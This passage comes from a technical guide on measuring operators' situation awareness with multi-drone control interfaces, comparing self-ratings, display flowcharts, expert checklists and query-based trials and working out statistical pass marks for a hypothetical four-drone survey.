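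The survey operator's position is harder, because B and D may need help while the operator is reading why C turned. One reasonable design would immediately show C's new route and the survey lines it will miss, and let the operator open the reasons when there is time. To test this, testers would have to make C turn while B's link is down and D is running out of charge.

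## Operator ratings and expert inspection

Operators can rate an interface in a few minutes after a flight, and an expert can inspect a display before anybody has flown with it. Both methods take less effort than a trial with queries, which needs a simulator, a record of the true situation and many hours of operators' time. They can find faults worth fixing before such a trial, but they can't establish whether operators know what their vehicles are doing.

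### Rating one's own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew, asks people to rate ten aspects of a task they have just finished. Three ratings are about the demands of the situation: how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four are about the attention people could supply: how alert they were, how well they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The last three are about understanding: how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. Testers add up the ratings in each group and calculate

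SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

Here *U* is the total for understanding, *D* for demand and *S* for supply. The bracketed term is demand minus supply, so people lose points when the task demands more attention than they can give. If each rating runs from 1 to 10, the score can range from −23 to 67.

Suppose two operators fly the same simulated survey. One notices B's lost link, C's detour and D's low battery, and the other notices none of them.

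| Ratings | Noticed all three problems | Noticed none |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |
| Demand | 8 + 8 + 7 = 23 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| Supply | 8 + 8 + 7 + 3 = 26 | 5 + 5 + 4 + 8 = 22 |
| SART | 20 − (23 − 26) = 23 | 21 − (8 − 22) = 35 |

An operator who misses a problem with the drones will rate their own understanding higher than one who notices it, because they sincerely believe the flight was easy and all four drones were healthy. People can't lower their ratings for an event they don't know about. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would probably have rated their understanding highly until their ship ran aground.

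In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared self-rated awareness with objective measures, such as scores on factual queries, and found that the two diverge. A team therefore can't use SART as an easier substitute for SAGAT or SPAM.

Another problem with subtracting demand is that it assumes people are less aware when a task is more demanding. This is true on average. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on a simulated inspection. But for 30% of participants, awareness didn't correlate with either workload measure, and for another 50% it correlated with only one. Someone who stays fully aware during a demanding task would still lose SART points for reporting the demand.

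Self-ratings are more useful as a measure of confidence. An operator who wrongly believes that a vehicle is still surveying may check if unsure, but probably won't if certain. Testers can ask operators how sure they are of each answer to a query, then look for the facts that operators get wrong with high confidence, since these most need an alert on the display.

### A vest that warns of hazards

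A recent experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three nearby vehicles or drones converged on the participant's vehicle. Participants watched camera views on three large screens, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate each hazard's direction while the screens were off, or used both the screens and the vest. They completed three trials in each condition and filled in the SART questionnaire after every trial.

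| What participants used | Average SART score, car | Average SART score, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 |

Scores were significantly higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest alone is enough for awareness of hazards.

The separate ratings suggest a more modest conclusion, because lower demand contributed more than half of the gain with both the drone and the car. With the drone, the score rose by 5.54 points when the vest replaced the screens. Working back from the average ratings, about 3.3 of those points came from lower demand, 2.0 from better understanding and 0.3 from greater supply. Participants did not rate their understanding significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone (p = 0.092). They rated it significantly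 higher with both (p = 0.009), which is better evidence that adding a vest to a display makes people feel they understand more.

People who could see nothing therefore rated their own awareness higher than people with four camera views rated theirs, largely because the task felt easier. This makes sense, since the vest indicated each hazard's direction and they had nothing else to monitor. But they wouldn't have known about anything approaching that the vest wasn't programmed to signal, so they couldn't have lowered their ratings to account for it.

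After each trial, participants said aloud how many hazards there had been, where they were and in what order they had come. The software had chosen the directions, so the researchers could have scored these reports for accuracy. That would have been a better measure than the ratings, but the paper gives only the ratings. The study supports the claim that people feel more aware with the vest, but it doesn't establish that they knew more. The differences in workload between the three conditions weren't significant, but the experiment had little power to detect a small increase, so it doesn't rule one out.

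Wang and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of SART, citing a direct comparison from 1998 in which SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to their confidence and their opinion of their own performance. They also cite an analysis of control room operators' ratings in which two of SART's three parts, demand and supply, grouped with workload, and only understanding did not. Their own data fit this pattern, since demand correlated with a separate workload questionnaire at 0.55 to 0.90 across the six conditions. They sensibly recommend reporting the three parts separately.

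### The MCH-UVD flowchart

Operators can rate the display instead of themselves. The Modified Cooper-Harper for Unmanned Vehicle Displays (MCH-UVD) adapts a scale that test pilots have long used to rate how an aircraft handles. Immediately after using a display, an operator follows a flowchart to a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Each rating from 3 to 10 stands for a particular kind of fault, so it also shows why the operator marked the display down.

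The first question in the flowchart is whether the operator can complete the mission safely. Operators who answer "no" choose a rating of 10 or 9, which makes a redesign mandatory. The others go on to the second question, whether the display helps with the mission. If it doesn't, they choose a rating from 8 to 5, for faults that require improvement. The last question is whether the display helps with replanning, and a "no" leads to a rating of 4 or 3, for faults that warrant improvement. Operators whose mission involves no replanning can skip this question. Ratings of 2 and 1 are for acceptable displays.

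Donmez and colleagues based the faults on four stages of a person's work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The table instead matches the faults to the three levels of situation awareness, with invented examples from the survey.

| Rating | Fault | Example | Level affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Critical information is missing, hard to find or out of date | Nothing indicates that B's link is down | Perception |
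| 9 | Controls are confusing or easy to misuse | The same lever does different things in C's different modes | Comprehension |
| 8 | Clutter distracts the operator, or alerts come too late | Motor temperatures crowd out D's battery warning | Perception |
| 7 | The display doesn't highlight what changed while the operator was busy | D's battery symbol turns amber while the operator is dealing with C | Perception |
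| 6 | Related information is scattered | D's charge, its distance from home and the wind are on separate screens | Comprehension |
| 5 | Actions take too many steps | Calling D home requires four menus | None (controls) |
| 4 | The display doesn't offer options, predict consequences or show uncertainty | There is no forecast of D's charge on landing | Prediction |
| 3 | The operator can't adjust the decision support | The planner won't accept a limit on C's detour | None (controls) |
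| 2 | Only matters of taste remain | The operator would like a different font | None |
| 1 | No faults | | None |

Faults that affect prediction rank low on this scale. An operator who can't predict when D will pass its point of no return could lose the drone, but the fault that best describes this problem is rated only 4. If the operator decides that the mission involves no replanning, the flowchart skips that fault.

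The ratings also depend on how the mission turned out. Donmez and colleagues use the crash near Nogales to illustrate a rating of 9 and the grounding of the Royal Majesty to illustrate a rating of 8. But a ship that has run aground hasn't completed its voyage safely, so an officer who followed the flowchart afterwards would have had to choose 9 or 10. A day earlier, the same officer would probably have thought the voyage was going well and rated the same display acceptable.

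Averaging these ratings can also mislead. If one operator gives a display a 10 because it doesn't show B's lost link, and another gives it a 2 because of the font, the average is 6, which is the rating for scattered information, a problem neither operator mentioned. Testers should report how many operators chose each rating and why.

### How well the flowchart works

Donmez and colleagues tested the flowchart with 60 people, whose average age was about 21. Half directed one simulated drone that searched a canal for ships, and the other half supervised four simulated ground robots that searched a warehouse for victims. After 12 minutes of practice and a 15-minute mission, each person rated the display with either the general flowchart or one written for that mission. The robot version, for example, replaced "Can the mission task be safely completed?" with "Can victims be located?"

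An observer also judged how often each person had misused the interface.

| Misuses of the interface | Display acceptable | Faults warrant improvement | Faults require improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few or none | 9 | 25 | 10 | 44 |
| Some or many | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

People with few or no misuses had about six times the odds of giving a better rating (odds ratio 6.16, 95% interval 1.89 to 20.09). The interval is wide, but its lower end is still above 1, which indicates an association.

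Donmez and colleagues take this as evidence that the scale measures what it should. However, everyone in a group used the same display, so the differences within each group came from the people. Those who struggled may have blamed the display, or noticed faults that others never ran into. Testers would need to compare displays known to differ in quality to find out whether the scale can be used to distinguish good displays from bad ones. The researchers chose not to make this comparison because the two missions were too different.

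The report states that nobody chose 1 or 2 and that participants therefore didn't think a redesign was mandatory. It almost certainly should have said "9 or 10", because its table shows nine "acceptable" ratings and the individual ratings in the appendix include nine 2s and no 1s, 9s or 10s.

The flowchart was more convincing as a way of finding faults. Of the 57 people who identified faults, 49 (86%) said it had helped, and 18 (32%) said they couldn't have recognised the faults without it. These are opinions, but participants also made specific complaints that a designer could act on, such as that the drone display didn't help them decide where to search and that the robot display didn't show obstacles in the robots' paths. After looking at all the ratings, 60% named faults besides the one they had chosen. Operators who give only a numerical rating may therefore leave faults unreported.

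Ratings did not differ significantly between the general and mission-specific versions. But six people using the specific version noticed that they couldn't judge distances on the robots' map from the video, so they had to place several markers to get a robot where they wanted it. Nobody using the general version mentioned this. Donmez and colleagues nevertheless concluded in a shorter 2010 paper that the specific versions had no major additional benefits. The general version is quicker to use because nobody has to rewrite it for each mission, but a team with few operators might find the extra work worthwhile.

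About 43% of participants found the tool's language too technical, and some said its questions had led them to the wrong rating. Nobody chose a rating of 7, which then stood for "change blindness", probably because it overlapped with 8. The researchers redefined 7 as poor support for switching between tasks, so the final version of the tool differs slightly from the one they tested.

The experiment included no queries about what the vehicles were doing, so nobody knows whether people who gave good ratings were also well informed. Zhang's later dissertation, *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, comes closer to answering this. Zhang gave 48 people one of three versions of a drone interface, deliberately designed to be easier or harder to use. Eight people per version also gave MCH-UVD ratings.

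| Measure | Enhanced version | Baseline version | Degraded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to queries | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Average MCH-UVD rating (lower is better) | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Query accuracy differed significantly between all three versions. The ratings didn't differ significantly overall, and on average the baseline version was rated better than the enhanced one. With only eight people per version, this isn't strong evidence that the scale fails, but it doesn't support using ratings in place of queries. The accuracy figures aren't a pure measure of awareness, because some queries were about the interface, such as how many "Delete" options one of its menus contained, rather than about the vehicle, such as its ground speed.

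### Scoring a display with a checklist

In expert inspection, an inspector checks a display against a list of recommendations and notes where it falls short, so no operators are needed. *Supervisory Control Interface Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles through GEDIS-UAV* (Lorite, Muñoz and colleagues, 2013) adapts such a list from one for industrial control rooms. The adapted guide, GEDIS-UAV, has ten headings: architecture, distribution, navigation, colour, text font, device status, process values, graphs and tables, data-entry commands, and alarms.

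The inspector scores several items under each heading, usually giving 5 for appropriate, 3 for medium and 0 for inappropriate. The score for a heading is the average of its item scores, and the overall index is the average of the ten heading scores. The guide recommends an index of at least 3 and considers 4 or more a good result.

Lorite and colleagues applied the guide to the control station of Sky-eye, a project to use drones against forest fires, and it scored 2.57 out of 5. The useful findings were that the altitude was hard to find, some text was too small, and alarms gave the operator too little information about what had failed. The team then proposed a new layout, gave it a perfect 5, and said it would minimise the possibility of human error. They reported no test with operators, so the 5 shows only that the new design follows the guide.

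A more basic weakness is that the index gives every heading the same weight. Situation awareness is one of five items under "alarms", so it accounts for 2% of the total. A display that scored 0 on that item and 5 on everything else would still have an index of 4.9. Sky-eye also earned full marks for the absence of blinking because it had no visual alarms, so an operator whose drone was losing power would get no visual warning.

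Zhang used a modified version of the GEDIS-UAV guide, which ranked the three drone interfaces in the same order as the queries did. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the guide works. Zhang had designed the interfaces to differ in usability and used the guide to check that they did. A random ranking would also have matched the queries one time in six. A harder test would be to score a dozen existing interfaces with the guide, then see whether the scores predict how accurately operators answer queries.

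### Inspecting drone C's display

The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) focuses more on what the automation is doing. Published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, it groups general requirements drawn from the research literature under ten themes. Three are especially relevant to situation awareness.

Observability and predictability have much the same meaning as in coactive design. The guide's example of observability is a navigation app that announces a new route because of an accident ahead. Its example of predictability is a green "armed" light on an autopilot panel, which shows the pilot that a descent will begin automatically. The third theme, directing attention, means alerting people to important changes early enough for them to act. For instance, one fighter jet system displays chevrons when it is about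 to take control to avoid hitting the ground.

The guide includes a short questionnaire in which people rate a system high, medium or low on each theme, then describe what works and what needs to improve. The descriptions are more useful to a designer than the ratings. Evaluators also used MITRE's items at Autonomous Warrior, a military exercise in 2018.

Suppose an inspector applies the guide to the display for drone C. C's symbol has just turned, a label in the status list reads "C: REPLANNING, AIRSPACE", and a line on the map shows the next 10 seconds of its flight.

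| Theme | What the guide asks for | What the inspector finds | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The reasoning behind an action | The label mentions airspace, but the map doesn't show the closed area | Shade the closed area |
| Observability | Notice of a change in the level of automation | Nothing indicates that C can now turn again without approval | Add "may turn without approval" to the label |
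| Observability | Projected future states and their uncertainty | There is no estimate of C's charge on landing | Show a range, such as 18% to 26% |
| Predictability | Intentions | The line is too short to show which side of the closed area C will pass | Draw the whole detour |
| Directing attention | An alert when the plan changes, in time to intervene | The label changes silently | Sound a short tone when C leaves its route |
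| Directing attention | Notice of information the automation didn't consider | C's planner ignored A's route | Warn the operator to check for a conflict with A |

This inspection might take an hour, and evaluators could work from a drawing of the display. The guide gives similar sample findings for Advanced IMPACT, a system that manages several vehicles. One listed strength was that the system could reroute vehicles around newly restricted airspace. But some of its automatic actions simply appeared in a list, and users had to investigate why those actions had started.

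An inspector can't determine whether the changes would work. The inspector was looking at C and already knew why it had turned, but the operator may be busy with B and D. The tone might alert the operator to C's turn, or it might fail to because it is the fourth tone in a minute. The longer line might help the operator predict C's route, or it might hide A's symbol.

Guides also give conflicting advice. GEDIS-UAV awards full marks for the number of screens only if there are four to eight, and Sky-eye got no points because it had one. McDermott and colleagues recommend using as few windows and screens as possible. They warn that the requirements in their own guide may also contradict one another, because no single system is meant to meet them all. An inspector has to decide which requirements suit the job, and the list of required facts from the task analysis is a good basis for that decision.

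Using several inspectors helps, provided they work separately before comparing findings. If each has a 40% chance of spotting a particular fault, the chance that at least one of three independent inspectors finds it is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. The figure will be lower if they share a background. For example, engineers who know what "REPLANNING" means may all miss that a new operator wouldn't understand it.

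### From complaints to queries

Ratings and inspections are most useful early on, when designers can change a display by redrawing a picture instead of rewriting software. Donmez and colleagues suggest using their flowchart even with mock-ups, and again as the design develops. Designers may have to guess why an operator scored low on a SAGAT query about D, but they know what to fix when an operator gives the display a 6 and writes "I had to add up the distance myself."

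The team can then design a test for each complaint or finding. If the inspector thinks the line for C is too short, the testers can show one group of operators the short line and another the full detour, then ask both groups which side of the closed area C will pass. If both groups answer equally well, the testers can keep the short line, which leaves more of the map clear. The team should also test whether operators know facts that nobody complained about, because operators can't report a problem they never noticed, such as a lost link.

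## Running a trial and reaching a verdict

If operators answer 85% of queries correctly with a new interface, the reason may be that the flights were easy, or that the operators were experienced enough to do as well with a much simpler one. Testers need to find out how much similar operators would know with a different interface, and then decide whether what operators know with the new one is enough.

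### Comparing like with like

A trial usually compares the new interface with the one operators already have. Both should be tested with the same drones, software, weather, link delays and events. If a new screen is introduced along with better replanning for drone C, operators' awareness may improve only because C has fewer problems. Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) compared one operator's performance with and without an automated assistant on the same ground control station, in a simulation of several small drones watching a wildfire. Keeping the station the same makes it easier to attribute a difference in performance to the assistant.

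Equal training is hard to arrange. An operator with 500 hours on the old interface and one hour on the new will probably do better with the old, even if the new one is better. Testers can recruit people who have used neither, or train everyone until they pass the same practice tasks and report how long the training took.

If each operator uses both interfaces, differences between people matter less, but practice can distort the comparison. Suppose the new interface raises scores by 5 percentage points and operators gain 8 points on their second flight whichever interface they use. If everyone starts with the old interface, the new one appears to be 13 points better. If half start with each, the new interface appears 13 points better in one half and 3 points worse in the other, which averages to the correct 5. Testers should also vary which scenario goes with which interface, so that the same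 interface doesn't always get the easier one.

Even when the order is balanced, an operator who learns from the new interface how drone B behaves without a link may use that knowledge with the old one, which makes the old one look better than it is. Testers can check for this by comparing only each operator's first flight.

Green and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommend comparing any military system that is supposed to improve awareness with the existing system. They also want the requirement to state which level of awareness should improve, and how. They cite an experiment Endsley published in 1988 that compared an old and a new avionics system. Objective tests showed that the upgrade helped operators find enemy aircraft.

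### Failures, workload and results

If a drone loses its link once in 200 flights, testers would have to watch about 5,800 ordinary flights to see 29 lost links. They therefore have to cause the failures themselves, but rarely enough that operators don't expect one every few minutes, and some flights should have no failures at all. The first failure an operator meets is the most informative because it is the only real surprise.

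Testers should also take measurements before, during and after the failure. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method, developed by Gorman and colleagues, for measuring the people and machines in a simulation in this way when a disturbance occurs. The committee considered the approach promising but wanted more research to validate such methods. In the survey, testers could ask about drone A before B's link fails, while the operator is dealing with B, and again five minutes later, because an interface might draw attention to B so effectively that the operator forgets A.

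A trial should measure workload, because operators may stay aware only by working at a rate they can't keep up. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on field exercises in which one person commanded a large swarm at US Army urban training sites. An algorithm combined five components of workload into a running estimate, which frequently crossed the threshold for overload. A single rating at the end of a mission could easily miss these peaks.

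Awareness and performance are only loosely related, so testers also have to record whether the drones returned and how much of the site they photographed. For example, two displays designed to help people follow events and spot changes had improved awareness in earlier experiments. But when experimenters later interrupted people during a simulated defence task, those with either display took longer to resume it and defended less effectively than those with neither.

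### One operator with 17 vehicles

IMPACT, a control station developed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners, lets one operator direct air, ground and sea vehicles by calling "plays". In an example from *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022), the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air. One program recommends a vehicle based on its travel time and fuel use, another plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

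Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that this approach supported effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. An evaluation in the same year compared IMPACT's interface with a baseline interface. Eight people each completed four one-hour trials, using both interfaces at two levels of mission complexity. They performed better with IMPACT's interface and preferred it. This is good evidence that the interface helped those eight people do the work, but only indirect evidence about awareness, because people can perform better when commands take fewer steps, even if they know no more about the vehicles.

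A later addition to IMPACT shows why a team shouldn't skip the comparison. Frost and colleagues asked 24 people to rate a window that listed the operator's tasks. Its average scores for look, icons, priorities and clarity were between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, but the same people complained that they had to open each task to see how much of it was finished. The team redesigned the window to show this at a glance but had not yet compared the new version with the old, so they didn't know whether it was better.

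In November 2018, researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States took an expanded system, Allied IMPACT, to the Autonomous Warrior exercise at Jervis Bay in Australia. It combined 22 components from 14 organisations. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles, six of them live and the rest simulated. The evaluation had two parts, each with different operators.

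| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| At the controls | An experienced operator of the system | The visiting experts |
| Role of the seven experts | Watch, comment and rate | Operate the system |
| Missions | Counter-smuggling, protecting a unit, an attack on a base | One hour with elements of all three, 4 types of event and 35 tasks |

Operators completed more than 92% of their missions on average and took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders. They answered a commander's queries in 69 seconds on average, with a spread of 45 seconds, and were right more than 95% of the time. Their awareness was "high" overall. Their workload was acceptable, although they dropped some less valuable tasks.

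Pongracic and colleagues don't divide these results between the live and simulated trials. The plan was to collect performance data while the experts operated the system, so the figures probably come mainly from the simulation. The figures can't be used to establish how well an operator answers queries when all the vehicles are real, with real weather and unreliable links.

The 95% accuracy is encouraging, but the commander's queries tested whether operators could give an answer, not whether they already knew it. An operator can search several screens in 69 seconds. That may be fast enough for a commander who wants a progress report, but it would be too slow for drone B's lost link, which the survey operator must notice within 10 seconds.

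The rating of "high" is weaker evidence. One expert commented, "I always felt like I had good situational awareness", which expresses confidence. Ratings of trust and teamwork, which used themes from MITRE's guide, varied somewhat. Pongracic and colleagues suggest that the system was immature or that the experts didn't fully understand it.

Six of the seven experts thought the system could reduce the number of operators needed, and all seven thought it could shorten response times. Both judgments compare the system with another way of working, but Pongracic and colleagues report no results from another interface. The trials support the claim that a trained person could use this system to direct a large mixed group of vehicles through these missions and answer questions about them. They don't establish how much of that success came from the displays, the automation or the skill of the operators.

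### When testers can't stop the action

A military system usually goes through a final operational test before units receive it, with realistic missions and often a live opposing force. Pausing the test to question operators would spoil the realism, even where it is possible. Green and colleagues found that testers measure operators' awareness inconsistently in these tests, mostly with questionnaires and rarely with objective methods.

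They consider established questionnaires sufficient for a system that might affect awareness but wasn't designed to improve it. For systems designed to improve awareness, as most command systems are, they want objective measures. An interface for remote vehicles belongs in this second group, because the operator has almost no other way to learn what the vehicles are doing.

Green and colleagues suggest a separate exercise for queries, which could take place in a simulator or in the field, with missions constrained enough that testers always know the true situation. The survey team could likewise run SAGAT in a simulator and use the real flights to check whether links, glare and weather cause problems the simulator missed.

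In the main exercise, testers can record how long an operator takes to respond to an important event, or ask an expert to rate actions that suggest awareness. Some evidence supports one such rating scale, designed for platoon leaders fighting in towns. Its scores correlate with answers to queries and predict performance. Testers who adapt it for drone operators would have to repeat the task analysis and couldn't assume that the new version worked as well. Actions can also mislead, since an operator who calls drone D home may be responding to its battery or may want to finish early.

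Green and colleagues also propose scoring soldiers' routine reports using the "essential elements of information", the facts that commanders most need. Suppose the testers know of 50 such facts. If an operator reports on 40 and gets 36 right, completeness is 80%, accuracy is 90%, and the operator has correctly reported 72% of the 50 facts.

Testers would also time the reports. In one example, the clock starts when the operator opens an image and stops when the report goes out, so a ten-minute delay in opening the image wouldn't count. A test of awareness should start the clock when the event happens. A busy operator may also know something and not report it, and reports of what is there now don't reveal what the operator expects next unless the commander asks. The method is still untested. It should be easiest to try in sensor tests, where testers choose the targets, and hardest in a free-running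 mock battle.

The US Defense Department has since issued newer guidance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development and treats human-machine teamwork and well-calibrated trust as critical subjects for testing. A companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September 2025. DTE&A, the office responsible for both guidebooks, says the second addresses the challenges of removing human operators from systems, though an aircraft with no pilot aboard still has someone at a screen who needs to know what it is doing.

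*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the department's AI office (CDAO), comes close to defining a test of awareness. It defines human-systems testing as evaluating how well a system helps people observe and orient to their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. "Observe" and "orient" roughly correspond to perception and comprehension, but the definition doesn't mention prediction. A tester who worked from it alone could evaluate a display thoroughly without asking operators where any vehicle would go next.

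### Setting the pass marks

A comparison can show that one interface is better than another, but both may be too poor to use. To reach a verdict, the team also needs to set pass marks before the trial.

Perception, comprehension and prediction each need a separate score, as does each event that could lead to the loss of a drone or an injury, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness.

The pass mark for detecting a critical event should depend on the consequences of missing it. Suppose a drone runs short of battery in one flight out of 50, and the company loses the drone whenever the operator fails to notice. With 90% detection, the company will lose a drone every 500 flights on average. With 99%, it will lose one every 5,000. The company can decide which loss rate it can accept, and the mark should be higher for flights over a crowded beach than for flights over a quarry.

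A trial measures detection in a sample of events, so it can only estimate the true detection rate. If operators detect nine events out of ten, the true rate might be 90%, but it could easily be 70%. To support a claim of at least 90%, the team needs a result that would be unlikely if the true rate were lower.

The simplest rule allows no misses. If the true rate is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of detecting all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. For a rate of 90%,

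0.9²⁸ = 0.052

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

With an interface whose true detection rate is 90%, operators would detect all 29 events less than 5% of the time, and with a worse interface they would do so even less often. If operators do detect all 29, the team can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Detecting 28 out of 28 would fall just short of that confidence level.

The numbers rise quickly for stricter claims. The last column gives the number of events needed if the rule allows one miss.

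| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Small trials can support only modest claims. If all seven experts at Autonomous Warrior had detected a particular event once each, the result would have supported a detection rate of at least 65%. A company that needs 99% may do better to change the system, for example by having D turn back automatically, than to test 299 operators.

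The rule that allows no misses also often fails good interfaces. An interface with a true rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing 29 events without a miss, and one with a true rate of 99% has a 75% chance. Using 46 events and allowing one miss raises the chance for the 99% interface to 92%. The team has to choose between the rules beforehand. If it plans 29 events, sees one miss and then adds 17 to reach 46, the chance of wrongly passing an interface with a true rate of 90% rises from under 5% to about 7%.

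### Thirty events from one operator

The calculation fails if the events aren't independent, and repeated events from one operator usually aren't. For example, an operator who has turned down the volume will miss the first lost link and probably the next ten.

In an extreme case, 80% of operators always notice a lost link and 20% never do. The true detection rate is 80%, so the interface should fail. If the team tests one operator 29 times, the chance of a perfect score is still 80%. With three operators and ten events each, the chance is 0.8³, or 51%. With 29 different operators and one event each, it falls to 0.8²⁹, which is less than 0.2%.

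In practice operators are less consistent than that, and statisticians estimate how much each extra event is worth from how similar one person's results are. With *m* events per operator, the total number of events is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If six operators face five lost links each and *r* is 0.5, the 30 events are worth only 10. Testers rarely know *r* before the trial, so the safest plan is to use about 30 operators and count each person's first encounter with each kind of event.

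Results from different operators may not be independent. If the same instructor told all 30 to watch the link indicator, they share an advantage that later operators may not have. If drone B always loses its link in the sixth minute while nothing else is happening, the trial supports a claim only about those conditions. Testers should vary which drone loses its link, when it happens and what else the operator is doing.

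### A verdict on the four-drone interface

The survey company now tests a new interface against its old one. It recruits 60 people who have used neither, trains them all to the same standard, and randomly assigns 30 to start with each interface. The groups later swap interfaces so that the company can also compare how each person does with both. The company applies its pass marks only to the first flights, in which every failure is a surprise.

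In each flight, B loses its link, C replans and D runs short of battery, at different times for different operators. Operators say aloud what they notice, and the simulation freezes for queries at moments that include D's three-minute deadline. Before the trial, the company requires an average score of at least 80% at each level, corrected for guessing, and at least 90% detection of four critical facts, both with 95% confidence. With 30 operators, the second rule allows no misses. The invented results are:

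| Measure | New interface | Old interface | Verdict on the new interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception queries | 93% | 78% | Pass |
| Comprehension queries | 88% | 80% | Pass |
| Prediction queries | 71% | 70% | Fail |
| Notices within 10 seconds that B's link is down | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | Pass |
| Notices within 20 seconds that C has left its route | 30 of 30 | 22 of 30 | Pass |
| Knows within 3 minutes that D can't get home | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 | Undecided |
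| Predicts D's point of no return to within 30 seconds | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | Fail |

The new interface's scores for perception, comprehension and prediction average 84%, so it would have passed if the only requirement were an overall average of 80%. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, each level's average is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Even with that uncertainty, perception and comprehension are clearly above 80% and prediction is clearly below it.

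"Undecided" is a separate result because 29 correct answers out of 30 support only a rate of at least 85%, although the true rate may well reach the required 90%. The company would need a second trial to find out, perhaps with 46 new operators and one miss allowed. For D's point of no return, 11 operators were wrong, and no reasonable amount of extra testing would change that result.

The comparison helps explain the failure. The new interface improved perception by 15 points, far more than chance would produce, but made almost no difference to prediction. D ran out of battery in 8 of the 30 first flights with the new interface and 10 with the old, a difference that could easily be luck. Workload ratings were similar. Operators with the new interface saw D's problem sooner but still called it back too late, because the screen warned them that D couldn't get home but didn't show where it had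 to turn round.

The designers could mark the point of no return on D's route, with a range to allow for the wind, and test the change on people who hadn't taken part before. They could also program D to turn back by itself. The operator would then no longer have to predict the point of no return, but would have to know that D was about to leave its survey line. The company would need to add that fact to its table of required facts.

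The new interface failed, but the old one did no better at prediction and much worse at perception. In the meantime, the company could reasonably switch to the new interface for short flights on which every drone carries a large reserve, and wait to use it on longer flights until operators can say when a drone has to turn back.
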